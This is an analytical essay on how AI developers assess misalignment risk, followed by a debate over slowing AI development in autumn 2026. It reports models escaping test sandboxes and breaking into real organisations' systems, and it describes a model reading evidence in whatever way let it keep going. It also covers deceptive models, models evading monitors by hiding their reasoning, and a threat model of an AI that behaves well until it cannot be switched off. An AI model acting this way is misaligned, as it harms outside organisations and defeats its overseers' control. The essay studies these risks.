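Some of the openness that Kokotajlo wants already exists. Anthropic, for example, publishes long assessments of the dangers of its own models. One of the latest covers Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that everyone can use the same model under the name Fable, with strong safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from the model's misalignment as "low". Mythos 5.2 is not a superintelligence, but anyone who hopes to learn about stronger systems from weaker ones has to start from assessments like this.

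### How Anthropic arrived at "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the argument behind the rating. For each later model, the company asks what has changed since then. The report covers the danger that a model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, making a later disaster more likely. It lists eight ways this could happen. For instance, a model might sabotage safety research or copy itself to computers that its makers don't control.

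Anthropic makes a separate argument for each of three kinds of misalignment:

| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful is it? | Would people prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known from past behaviour | It exists, but the expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe, and present across most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Only somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe, and limited to certain situations | The expected harm is low | Likely |

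The second row depends heavily on severe misalignment being "very unlikely", for which Anthropic gives four reasons. Earlier models didn't show such misalignment, models that researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned were easy to spot, the training process probably didn't produce it, and the tests found none. Anthropic says each reason makes severe misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so "very unlikely" has to come from combining them. Suppose you start with a 50% chance of severe misalignment, and each reason would look this good a third of the time if the model were severely misaligned and every time if it weren't. Your estimate should fall to about 1% if the four reasons are independent, but only to 25% if they would all look good from the same cause, such as the model hiding its misalignment well.

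Anthropic therefore begins by claiming that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that people rely on. If this claim is wrong, finding no misalignment is poor evidence that there is none.

Anthropic gives its risk rating in words, without a number. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from the company's models "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic (2026) also rated the risk from Mythos 5 "very low" in its system card, the document that describes a new model's tests, after correcting a summary that had said "low". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the rating to "low", although the model had misbehaved less than Mythos 5 in the company's audit. Anthropic had become less certain because of incidents that its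 tests had failed to predict.

Mowshowitz, who has reviewed many of these documents, tentatively agrees that the risk from Mythos 5.2 is low. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he calls such ratings "a function of vibes", because Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then simply decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. He thinks it should have decided differently about the model's ability to speed up AI research, given METR's estimate of how much faster the company was already progressing. If he is right, assessments will also go out of date faster.

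### Twenty-six leaky sandboxes

Anthropic's tests included an automated audit of the model's behaviour, impossible tasks, and checks of how well the model could evade monitors. The easiest figures to interpret are about sandboxes, isolated environments that limit which files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test in which a model is given a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something useful left outside.

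*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, says the test uses 26 kinds of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. The instructions may stress urgency, but they never tell or allow the model to leave the sandbox. A second, secure sandbox around the first prevents real damage.

In its November 2026 article on the release, the trade publication Help Net Security gives figures that appear to come from this test. How often the models "escape" depends on what one counts. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The newest models reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, and used what they found without reasonable authorisation in 0.6% to 1.6%.

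The rates also depend on the instructions. When researchers described the sandbox and its limits, and told the models to stop and report if they lacked permission, attempts to reach outside it fell by 68% to 96%. A few sentences of instruction can change the result about as much as a new model does. Anthropic hasn't fully established why its newer models do better, and warns against treating the results as rates for real use.

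### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a model passes every one of *n* independent tests. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still give a clean record 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 clean runs, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. But a model that fails 0.1% of the time has a 95% chance of failing at least once in the next 3,000 uses. If a single failure could be a catastrophe, the bound has to be far lower, and showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes three million clean runs.

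While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic caught the model working around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. At a rate of 0.01%, a run of 3,000 tests would include no instance of this 74% of the time.

The tests also have to be independent. If a model passed 1,700 sandbox scenarios, the bound would be about 0.18%. But if all scenarios in the same kind of sandbox succeed or fail together, the 1,700 scenarios amount to only 26 tests, and the bound is about 11%.

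Even if the tests are independent, the bound applies to real use only if the tests resemble real use and the tested model is the one people will use. The second condition holds only roughly even for Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but it based this assessment on an early version and recorded its observations nearly seven weeks before the release. That gap may not matter much, but a more capable successor is a different model and has no clean runs until it is tested itself.

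### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, weakens the other condition, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently when it does not. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic also found that the model voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, and says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

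If a model had 3,000 clean runs but suspected a test in 96% of them, only 120 runs would be free of suspicion. In the worst case, the model behaved well in the other 2,880 only because it suspected a test. Only the 120 would then count, and the bound would rise from 0.1% to 3/120, or 2.5%. It could be even higher, because a model may suspect a test without saying so.

That is the worst case, because a model can suspect it is in a test and still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic therefore also used tools that read the model's internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that these readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the audit's transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes behaviour.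 This gap is serious because all 3,000 runs count as evidence if the model behaves the same with and without the suspicion, as Anthropic asks it to.

The direction is not obvious either, because a model that thinks nothing is real may also behave worse.

### The harm was in the old test records

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to search its own test records, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. It found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to the systems of real organisations, and in August it found a fourth, which had happened in January. All four took place in hacking exercises of a kind Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model. The instructions said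 there was no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left it available.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept saying that everything around them was simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the record of the incidents, adding clearer signs that the systems were real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence out of context were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The company found no goals beyond the exercise and no attempt to hide anything.

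Anthropic admits that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" the incidents. The company had never run a hacking exercise that contained signs of being both simulated and real and that couldn't be solved within the permitted limits. When Anthropic later recreated such a situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

More tests of the old kind would have helped little. The three incidents found in July involved six of roughly 141,000 runs, so a random sample of 3,000 runs would have had only a 12% chance of including any of those six. In the recreated situation, three runs would have had a 99% chance of showing the problem. The testers needed to think of the right situation, which would be harder for people to do with a much more capable system.

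According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in a test that deliberately allowed internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The test could do harm because it resembled real use more closely than a sealed simulation does. Nobody could responsibly run such a realistic test on a system able to cause a catastrophe.

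### A release that OpenAI called off

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it because it fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI could make this decision by comparing test results with a standard, without estimating the probability of catastrophe or predicting what the model would do in the world.

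A failed test is often more informative than a passed one. A failure exposes a real problem, because a model with both the aim and the ability to pass would have passed. A pass may come from a good model or from one that hides its faults.

A pass is even less informative after repeated attempts. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company may have removed the cause of the bad results, or only the behaviour that its tests measure. If each flawed model had a 20% chance of passing by luck, a company that kept building flawed models until one passed would have a 67% chance of releasing one within five attempts. New tests for each attempt would reduce this danger if they covered different faults.

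### Going up one step at a time

If there are many models between Mythos 5.2 and a superintelligence, people can extrapolate in steps. They can assess each model, predict how the next will behave, and correct their methods when a prediction is wrong. Anthropic (2025) did something like this in its pilot report. It argued mainly from evidence about Claude Opus 4 and stated the conditions under which the argument would also cover a later model. Claude Opus 4.1 met those conditions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not, so the company could not simply apply its conclusion to them.

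The 2026 incidents partly support this approach, because milder forms of the same behaviour had come first. Anthropic had already reported that Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, searched for users' credentials in ways it shouldn't have, and that Fable 5, in a business simulation, found excuses for fixing prices after describing the practice as unethical. People could therefore have foreseen the kind of failure, though not its severity. Anthropic has since found that more alignment training reduces biased reasoning, which it could learn only because a model had failed while the damage was still limited. Dario Amodei's proposal for staged development relies on the same idea.

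But the changes from one model to the next are uneven. Unauthorised use of outside resources in the sandbox test fell from 25.8% for Mythos 5 to 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. Another halving would have given about 6% for Mythos 5.2, but the rate was at most 1.6%. A tendency that can shrink about eightfold between two models might also grow that much. Mythos 5 had itself been an unwelcome surprise, since Anthropic had called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far "by a significant margin".

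*Section 4a*, a summary of part of Mythos Preview's system card, also reports that Anthropic thought this model probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any it had released. A model can misbehave less often than its predecessors and still pose more risk. If it misbehaves a tenth as often but can do a hundred times as much damage each time, the expected damage is ten times as high. Step-by-step development remains safe only if failures become rarer at least as fast as they become more harmful.

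### The clerk who steals only once

The method could still fail at a threshold, even if every earlier step went well. Suppose a bank clerk plans to steal only once, when the sum is large enough to retire on. Until then, the clerk's record will be as clean as an honest colleague's, so studying the records won't tell them apart. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that a misaligned AI system would likewise behave well until nobody could switch it off. Its behaviour could change at that point even if its goals stayed the same and its abilities had grown smoothly.

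If you think there is a 10% chance that a model is like the dishonest clerk, 3,000 clean runs give you no reason to change that estimate, and neither do three million, because both kinds of model would produce them. The 3/*n* bound would be correct for the situations in the tests but would not apply to the one that matters. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that there may be no second try, nobody could learn from a failure there either.

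This is a strong argument against relying on good behaviour alone. But it assumes that a model can hide its goals while it is still weak, throughout training and from researchers who can read part of its internal activity. A model that was only beginning to deceive would probably make mistakes and get caught. People can also test whether a model is able to hide things, separately from whether it wants to. If it clearly can't, its clean record is much stronger evidence of safety. This is why Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities comes first in its argument.

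The evidence for that claim is getting weaker. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling what its written reasoning shows and at completing secret side tasks undetected. AISI reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, those that read the model's reasoning failed to detect it, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. *Loss of Oversight*, an AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based partly on 25 expert interviews, examines how AI systems may become harder to audit before release, monitor in use and investigate after an incident.

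Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations that models may be better at hiding than the company believes, and that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If Anthropic had to drop its claim that its models can't hide well, more clean results from behavioural tests would add little. The company would then need better ways to read what goes on inside a model, or limits that hold even if the model is misaligned.

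## The calls of autumn 2026 to slow AI development: caution, fear and decisions without a reliable probability

Two months before Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos 5.2 as "low", Evan Hubinger, the head of its alignment science team, gave a much more alarming estimate for future systems. He was publicly agreeing with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards superintelligence. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger wrote, in a post that the computer scientist Cal Newport quotes, and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one.

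Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Dozens of politicians called for new safety rules, as Thompson (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*. Within a week, Amodei had published his call for a slowdown. Much of the argument that followed was about whether Hubinger should have given a number at all.

### What people hear in "more than 10%"

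When a surgeon says that an operation has a 10% chance of killing the patient, the patient assumes that the figure comes from records of similar operations, in which about a hundred of every thousand patients died. No such records exist for AI. Valentine (2026) argues in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* that listeners make the same assumption about an AI researcher's number, because most of the probabilities they meet, such as rain forecasts and polls, come from an established procedure. If a financial adviser told you that your savings had a 0.05% chance of being wiped out and later admitted to guessing, you would be angry, even if the guess was sincere.

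Valentine suggests some ways around this and finds a fault in each. A researcher can explain that there are no good models and that 20% is only what they would say if forced, but the explanation gets lost when somebody quotes the number. "A small but serious chance" leaves unclear how small the chance is. Citing a survey of other researchers doesn't give the speaker's own view, and declining to give a number conveys hardly anything.

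Hubinger's figure was 10% over ten years. Within days, the Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) moved the deadline to 2030, perhaps because Coxon had written that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean only about a 4% chance by the end of 2030.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", but also that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The economist Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, agrees with the second remark and questions the use of such a number. He describes a maker of mainframe computers whose planners had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Even a perfect forecast would not have helped them, because they hadn't considered that people might do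 their computing on laptops and games consoles. Similarly, two governments could agree on a 10% chance of extinction and still not know whether to guard laboratories, power stations or the AI companies themselves.

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) wants AI researchers to keep warning people, but without giving numbers. He points out that epidemiologists had earlier outbreaks to study during the Covid pandemic, while nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI. But without a number, listeners can't tell whether the person warning them means a risk of 10% or one in a million.

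In *The contagion of fear*, the computer engineer Cantrill (2026) accuses people like Coxon of abusing the public's trust. When he was a first-year student, he and some friends told a room full of people writing term papers that a virus was spreading through the computers. People screamed, pulled out cables and lost their work, and some still believed in the virus after the pranksters confessed. Cantrill thinks fear of extinction spreads among experts in a similar way, until the number of frightened experts looks like evidence. This is a real danger, because people who get their opinions from one another are not independent witnesses. But unlike Cantrill, who knew there was no virus, Hubinger was saying what he believes, and if he is right, keeping quiet would have been a greater abuse of trust.

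Cantrill also doubts the danger itself. He argues that AI can act in the physical world only as far as people permit, and that robots can't get it past that limit today and don't look likely to within ten years. Like Kaveh's point about hauling and building, this is a good reason to doubt a short deadline. It is less reassuring about permission, because in the hacking incidents that Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026, a setup mistake had given the models access that nobody meant them to have.

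The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks arguing about the number already concedes too much. He thinks the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of geniuses whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that journalists hardly asked where Hubinger's claim came from. The AI researcher David Krueger rejected the related charge that warnings of extinction are a publicity stunt. In testimony to Canada's parliament, published on openparliament.ca, he allowed that company heads may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, but said the concern is decades old. The dates support this, since Good wrote about an intelligence explosion in 1965 and Vinge about extinction in 1993.

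Ball is right that building AI doesn't make somebody an expert on extinction, but Hubinger's work does make him an expert on whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning a superintelligence. That part of his post didn't depend on a probability, and it was more specific than anything in Coxon's post. Fortune (2026) reports that the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" because he gave no examples of negligence that anyone could correct.

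### Disputes that may outlast the decision

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for TIME, Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, five times Hubinger's figure. Irving used to be chief scientist at AISI and now holds that post at Resolution, a new organisation that studies how to align superintelligence. He says the number isn't precise, and he uses it to convey that several of the most basic disputes about AI are still open. He doesn't expect anyone to settle them until it is too late to change course, so people will have to act without the answers, and he wants them to pause AI development now.

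Irving thinks an AI system would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of his essay, lists them as hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordination between agents. All four are close to what AI companies train for. RAND's team had also required that the system be able to keep operating without people, an ability that none of these skills obviously provides.

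Irving and Amodei, who both used to work at OpenAI, have an unresolved dispute about whether a model trained on good behaviour will keep behaving well as it is scaled up. Irving told the 80,000 Hours podcast that they were already sketching out the question on blackboards in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought the good behaviour would last. Irving expects an abrupt change somewhere between human level and superintelligence, which would mean that all the evidence so far comes from before that change. His example is Sparrow, a DeepMind model that had learned to answer factual questions without being racist. When its developers also taught it to write poetry, it still answered questions properly but readily wrote horrible poems about racism. The interviewer suggested that stronger models wouldn't make such a crude mistake. Irving accepts that they may generalise better, but thinks people rely too much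 on such generalisation.

Another dispute is about whether models trained on short tasks could learn to take over the world. Rohin Shah, who worked with Irving at DeepMind, has argued that they couldn't, because companies train models on tasks that last a week, or a month at most. Irving answers that a plan can take years even if each part takes a week. For example, a builder who has only done one-week jobs can still build a house by spending the first week on the drawings and then doing the work a week at a time.

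The long disagreement between Irving and Amodei is decent evidence that such disputes won't end soon. It isn't evidence for a probability of 50%, because an open dispute doesn't make both answers equally likely. It also doesn't follow that people should pause, unless a pause would help. If nobody can learn the answers without building a superintelligence, the same disputes might remain after a ten-year pause.

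Irving thinks research could settle some of them by using mathematical models and small experiments to reproduce obstacles that will matter for much stronger systems. Researchers found one obstacle by having people debate physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with a long, plausible argument whose mistake neither side could find. AI systems that check one another's work might fail in the same way, and Irving knows of no good solution.

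Opponents of a pause reply that alignment researchers achieved little before 2020, when they had no general language models to study and mostly did theory and toy experiments. A pause now would leave researchers with far better models to study than they had then. But if the pause lasted long enough, they might again be studying systems very unlike the ones that matter.

### Ninety days at a time

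Amodei wants to slow AI development without pausing it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless. In November he proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, let outsiders test them and give evaluators a place inside the company. Governments could block risky training. Developers would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes this as a speed limit to keep AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving AI. He complains that Amodei asserts more than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their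 job.

Amodei rejects the picture of AI as "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends heavily on what people do. He is right, and this makes any p(doom) of limited use to a government. Someone who thinks extinction is 50% likely whatever people do has no reason to delay AI, but someone who thinks it is only 1% likely may have a very good reason if they expect a delay to halve the chance.

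A short wait is useful only if people learn something from it that they can act on. Ninety days of testing one model would reveal a lot about the next if Amodei is right about how good behaviour carries over. But if Irving is right, the tests would mostly add evidence that stops being useful at the crucial moment.

Narayanan and Kapoor would apply a different standard. They favour policies that help whatever the level of risk, and in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* they are especially wary of measures that impose heavy burdens on some people and much lighter ones on others. For example, if a government restricts the open release of AI models, the people who would have benefited from open models lose that benefit because of a danger that may not exist. Outside testing should meet their standard fairly easily, since it would also catch models that break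 into companies' computers. A long pause would not, because it would mainly protect against a catastrophe for which nobody can justify a probability estimate.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. A company in the lead may well gain from rules that slow everybody down. That is a good reason to have somebody else write the rules, though it doesn't make them bad.

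### One table and several rules

If nobody can justify a probability, can a government still decide rationally? Suppose it can let AI development go ahead or delay it for some years, and that AI will turn out to be either benign or not. The values in this table are invented:

| | AI is benign | AI is not benign |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | +100 | −10,000 |
| Delay | +80 | −5,000 |

Delay reduces the payoff by 20 if AI is benign, because the benefits arrive later. If AI is not benign, delay halves the loss, because people have more time to prepare.

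The expected value of an option is the average of its results, with each result weighted by its probability. If *p* is the probability that AI is not benign, then

go ahead: 100(1 − *p*) − 10,000*p* = 100 − 10,100*p*

delay: 80(1 − *p*) − 5,000*p* = 80 − 5,080*p*

Delay is better when 5,020*p* is more than 20, or *p* is above about 0.4%. At 10%, going ahead is worth −910 and delay −428. At 50%, the figures are −4,950 and −2,460. A government that accepted this table could therefore delay without knowing whether Hubinger or Irving was closer to the truth. But the 0.4% depends on the invented values, and if both losses were a tenth as large, delay would be better only above about 4%.

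Some decision rules don't use probabilities. One is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. The worst result is −10,000 for going ahead and −5,000 for delay, so the maximin choice is delay.

Minimax regret means choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse off you are than if you had known the truth and chosen accordingly. If AI is benign, the regret is 0 for going ahead and 20 for delay. If it isn't, the regret is 5,000 for going ahead and 0 for delay. The maximum regret is 20 for delay and 5,000 for going ahead, so you would again choose delay.

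A person can also use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, defends such imprecise probabilities for cases where any single figure would be arbitrary. Under a rule called maximality, a person prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in their range. Someone whose range is 1% to 50% should prefer delay, because it has the higher expected value throughout that range. Someone whose range is 0.1% to 50% has no preference, because at 0.1% going ahead is worth about 90 and delay 75. The agnostic in the dispute between Cowen and Alexander can reason this way, but won't always get an answer.

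### A rival who doesn't wait

Delay does well in the table partly because there is nobody else in it. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic, said after Coxon's resignation that companies keep building AI out of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, as Fortune (2026) reports. To include such a competitor, the table needs another column:

| | AI is benign | AI is not benign | AI is safe only in careful hands, and a careless rival is close behind |
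|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | +100 | −10,000 | +100 |
| Delay | +80 | −5,000 | −12,000 |

In the new column, a careful developer succeeds if it goes ahead, but if it delays, the rival builds the system first. The value of −12,000 is based on the assumption that a careless developer's failure would leave people even less chance of recovering than a careful developer's would.

Suppose that the chance that AI is not benign is still 10%, and let *q* be the chance of the new column. Delay now has the higher expected value only if

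500 > 20(0.9 − *q*) + 12,100*q*

which means only if *q* is below about 4%. If *q* is 2%, going ahead is worth −910 and delay −670, so delay is still better. If *q* is 5%, going ahead is still worth −910 but delay is worth −1,032, and the answer has flipped.

Maximin and minimax regret also switch to going ahead. The worst result of delay is now −12,000, and its maximum regret is 12,100, against 5,000 for going ahead. Both rules would switch even if the chance of a careless rival were one in a million, because neither uses probabilities. Adding a column in which going ahead provokes a war worth −15,000 could switch them back to delay. Rules that avoid probabilities depend heavily on which possibilities people list, much as the answer did when Alexander counted the things the aliens might want.

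A government using expected value now has to weigh the danger of a disaster caused by a careless rival against the danger that AI is not benign. With these values, delay is better only if the first is less than about two-fifths as likely as the second, and nobody can measure either probability.

DiGiovanni uses a pause in AI development as an example of a decision that may have no clear answer. A pause could give safety research and political institutions time to catch up. It could also come too early to be useful, lead to a sudden jump in AI ability when it ended, or slow only the careful developers. DiGiovanni imagines a person who has weighed all this and can't say whether a pause would make extinction more or less likely. This person shouldn't change their mind just because a letter in favour of a pause now has 40,000 signatures instead of 34,000. They can still choose on other grounds,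 for instance because they think it wrong to gamble with the lives of people who haven't agreed to it.

How likely the new column is, in which a careless rival builds first, depends on who delays. A company that stops on its own has good reason to worry about such rivals, and Irving says it is hard for any one actor to slow down alone. But he thinks the agreement of fewer than ten people would probably be enough. If they all stopped and could check on one another, a careless rival would have hardly any chance of building first, and delay would again be the better choice. Cowen, who thinks nobody can stand still, sees no chance of such an agreement. However, the companies' reason for carrying on is weaker than it sounds, because if two companies each continue on the grounds that the other is less careful, at least one of them is wrong.

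This problem affects Amodei's waits less than it would a long pause. A company with a six-month lead can wait ninety days and still be ahead. A second wait would use up the lead unless the company's rivals had to wait too, so the waits need to be required by law rather than promised by one company. An American law would still not bind developers in China.

### Pascal's wager

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as believers even if God probably doesn't exist, because an infinite reward outweighs anything they could lose. Arguments about extinction can work in the same suspicious way, with a loss so large that its probability hardly matters. If we replace the two losses in the first table with −10 billion and −5 billion, delay has the higher expected value whenever the chance that AI is not benign exceeds one in 250 million. Nobody could show that the chance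 is lower than that.

Hubinger and Irving can reply that they aren't talking about tiny chances. Insuring a house against fire isn't usually considered a Pascal's wager, even though the chance of a fire in any one year is well under 1%. If the chance they are concerned about really is 10% or 50%, their case for caution doesn't need an infinite loss, or even an especially large one.

That answers the objection about the size of the danger, but a particular action may still have only a tiny effect on it. If one mathematician's work reduced the probability of extinction by one in a billion, the calculation that gave Gowers eight million lives would still give eight, which is a good result for a career. But nobody can tell whether work with such a small effect would reduce the probability or increase it, for example by helping a company build a dangerous system sooner.

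The argument for delaying AI has a similar problem to Pascal's wager, which overlooks that there might be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. For every far-fetched way a delay could prevent extinction, someone can think of a far-fetched way it could cause extinction, such as by holding up an AI system that would have stopped a deadly epidemic. When there is no evidence for either story, the size of the possible loss doesn't help anyone choose. But there is some evidence about AI. Models have broken into real companies' systems, and some developers admit that they have no plan for superintelligence. So the case for caution is not simply Pascal's wager, though it becomes more like it as the probabilities get smaller.

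### When precaution forbids every option

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protective action before a serious harm has been proved likely. Governments adopted a mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This version is compatible with Cantrill's demand for extraordinary evidence before anyone believes that AI will kill everybody, since people can take a precaution without believing that the harm will happen.

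A stricter version forbids an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe. This can forbid every option, because nobody can show that it is safe either to go ahead with AI or to delay it. During a delay, a careless rival might build it first, and people may die of diseases that AI would have cured. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

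Defenders of precaution can restrict the strict rule to extinction. This answers the objection about diseases, but not the one about the rival, since in that case both options might lead to extinction. They can also prefer reversible steps. A government can end a delay at any time, while nobody may be able to switch off a superintelligence. This is a good reason to favour delay, other things being equal. But deaths during the delay are irreversible too, so someone still has to weigh them against the risk from a superintelligence.

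About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would cost 30 million lives. Extinction would kill more than eight billion. A one-year delay would therefore save more lives than it cost only if it reduced the probability of extinction by at least

30 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.37 percentage points

For somebody who agrees with Irving, this is a small part of the danger. But if the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is right, the delay would be worth it only if it removed nearly all of the danger. So the probability matters after all when a measure has serious downsides, and Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to ask where it came from. Counting everyone who might be born in future would make the case for delay much stronger, but it would also bring back the enormous losses that make Pascal's wager suspicious.

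### Fear and caution

Futrelle (2026) urges readers of *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* to "be afraid, and regulate aggressively". People can do either without the other. A pilot who goes through a checklist before every flight is cautious but probably not afraid, while a nervous passenger is afraid but can't make the flight safer.

Most people are more like the passenger. The Irish Times asked whether it still makes sense to invest in a pension. If there is a 10% chance that everyone will be dead before they can draw one, the average payout is a tenth lower, as it might be with a slightly worse fund. That is hardly a reason to stop saving. To be cautious, most people need to do little more than pay attention and perhaps support politicians who take the danger seriously.

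Fear can make people feel they must do a great deal without making them careful. Gowers wondered whether he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of extinction within five years and made no big effort to reduce it. Such worries had made him resist thinking about the subject. The students in Cantrill's story did act on their fear of a virus that didn't exist, and they lost their work as a result.

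Governments have more power to act, but they also impose burdens on people who may disagree, so they need reasons that don't depend on being frightened. Fear can also push them in either direction. Fear of extinction is a reason to slow down, but fear of a less responsible competitor is one of the reasons Marks gave for why companies keep building, and fear of China could lead a government to hurry. Being cautious involves more specific and tedious work, such as paying for independent testers, giving them access, and deciding in advance which results would stop a model. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) supports a slowdown while admitting that it will be practically and politically hard.

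Uncertainty can justify precautions that require little sacrifice, but it is not in itself a reason to expect the worst. A government can require outside testing without deciding whether the chance of extinction is 0.4% or 50%, because testing would also protect people against ordinary hacking and fraud. But someone who has examined the evidence and put the chance at 10% can reasonably be afraid, as most patients would be before an operation with a 10% risk of death. To justify a long pause, its supporters can't rely on uncertainty alone. They have to show that the pause would reduce the danger enough to outweigh what people would lose by waiting, and that it would not just let somebody less careful take the lead.
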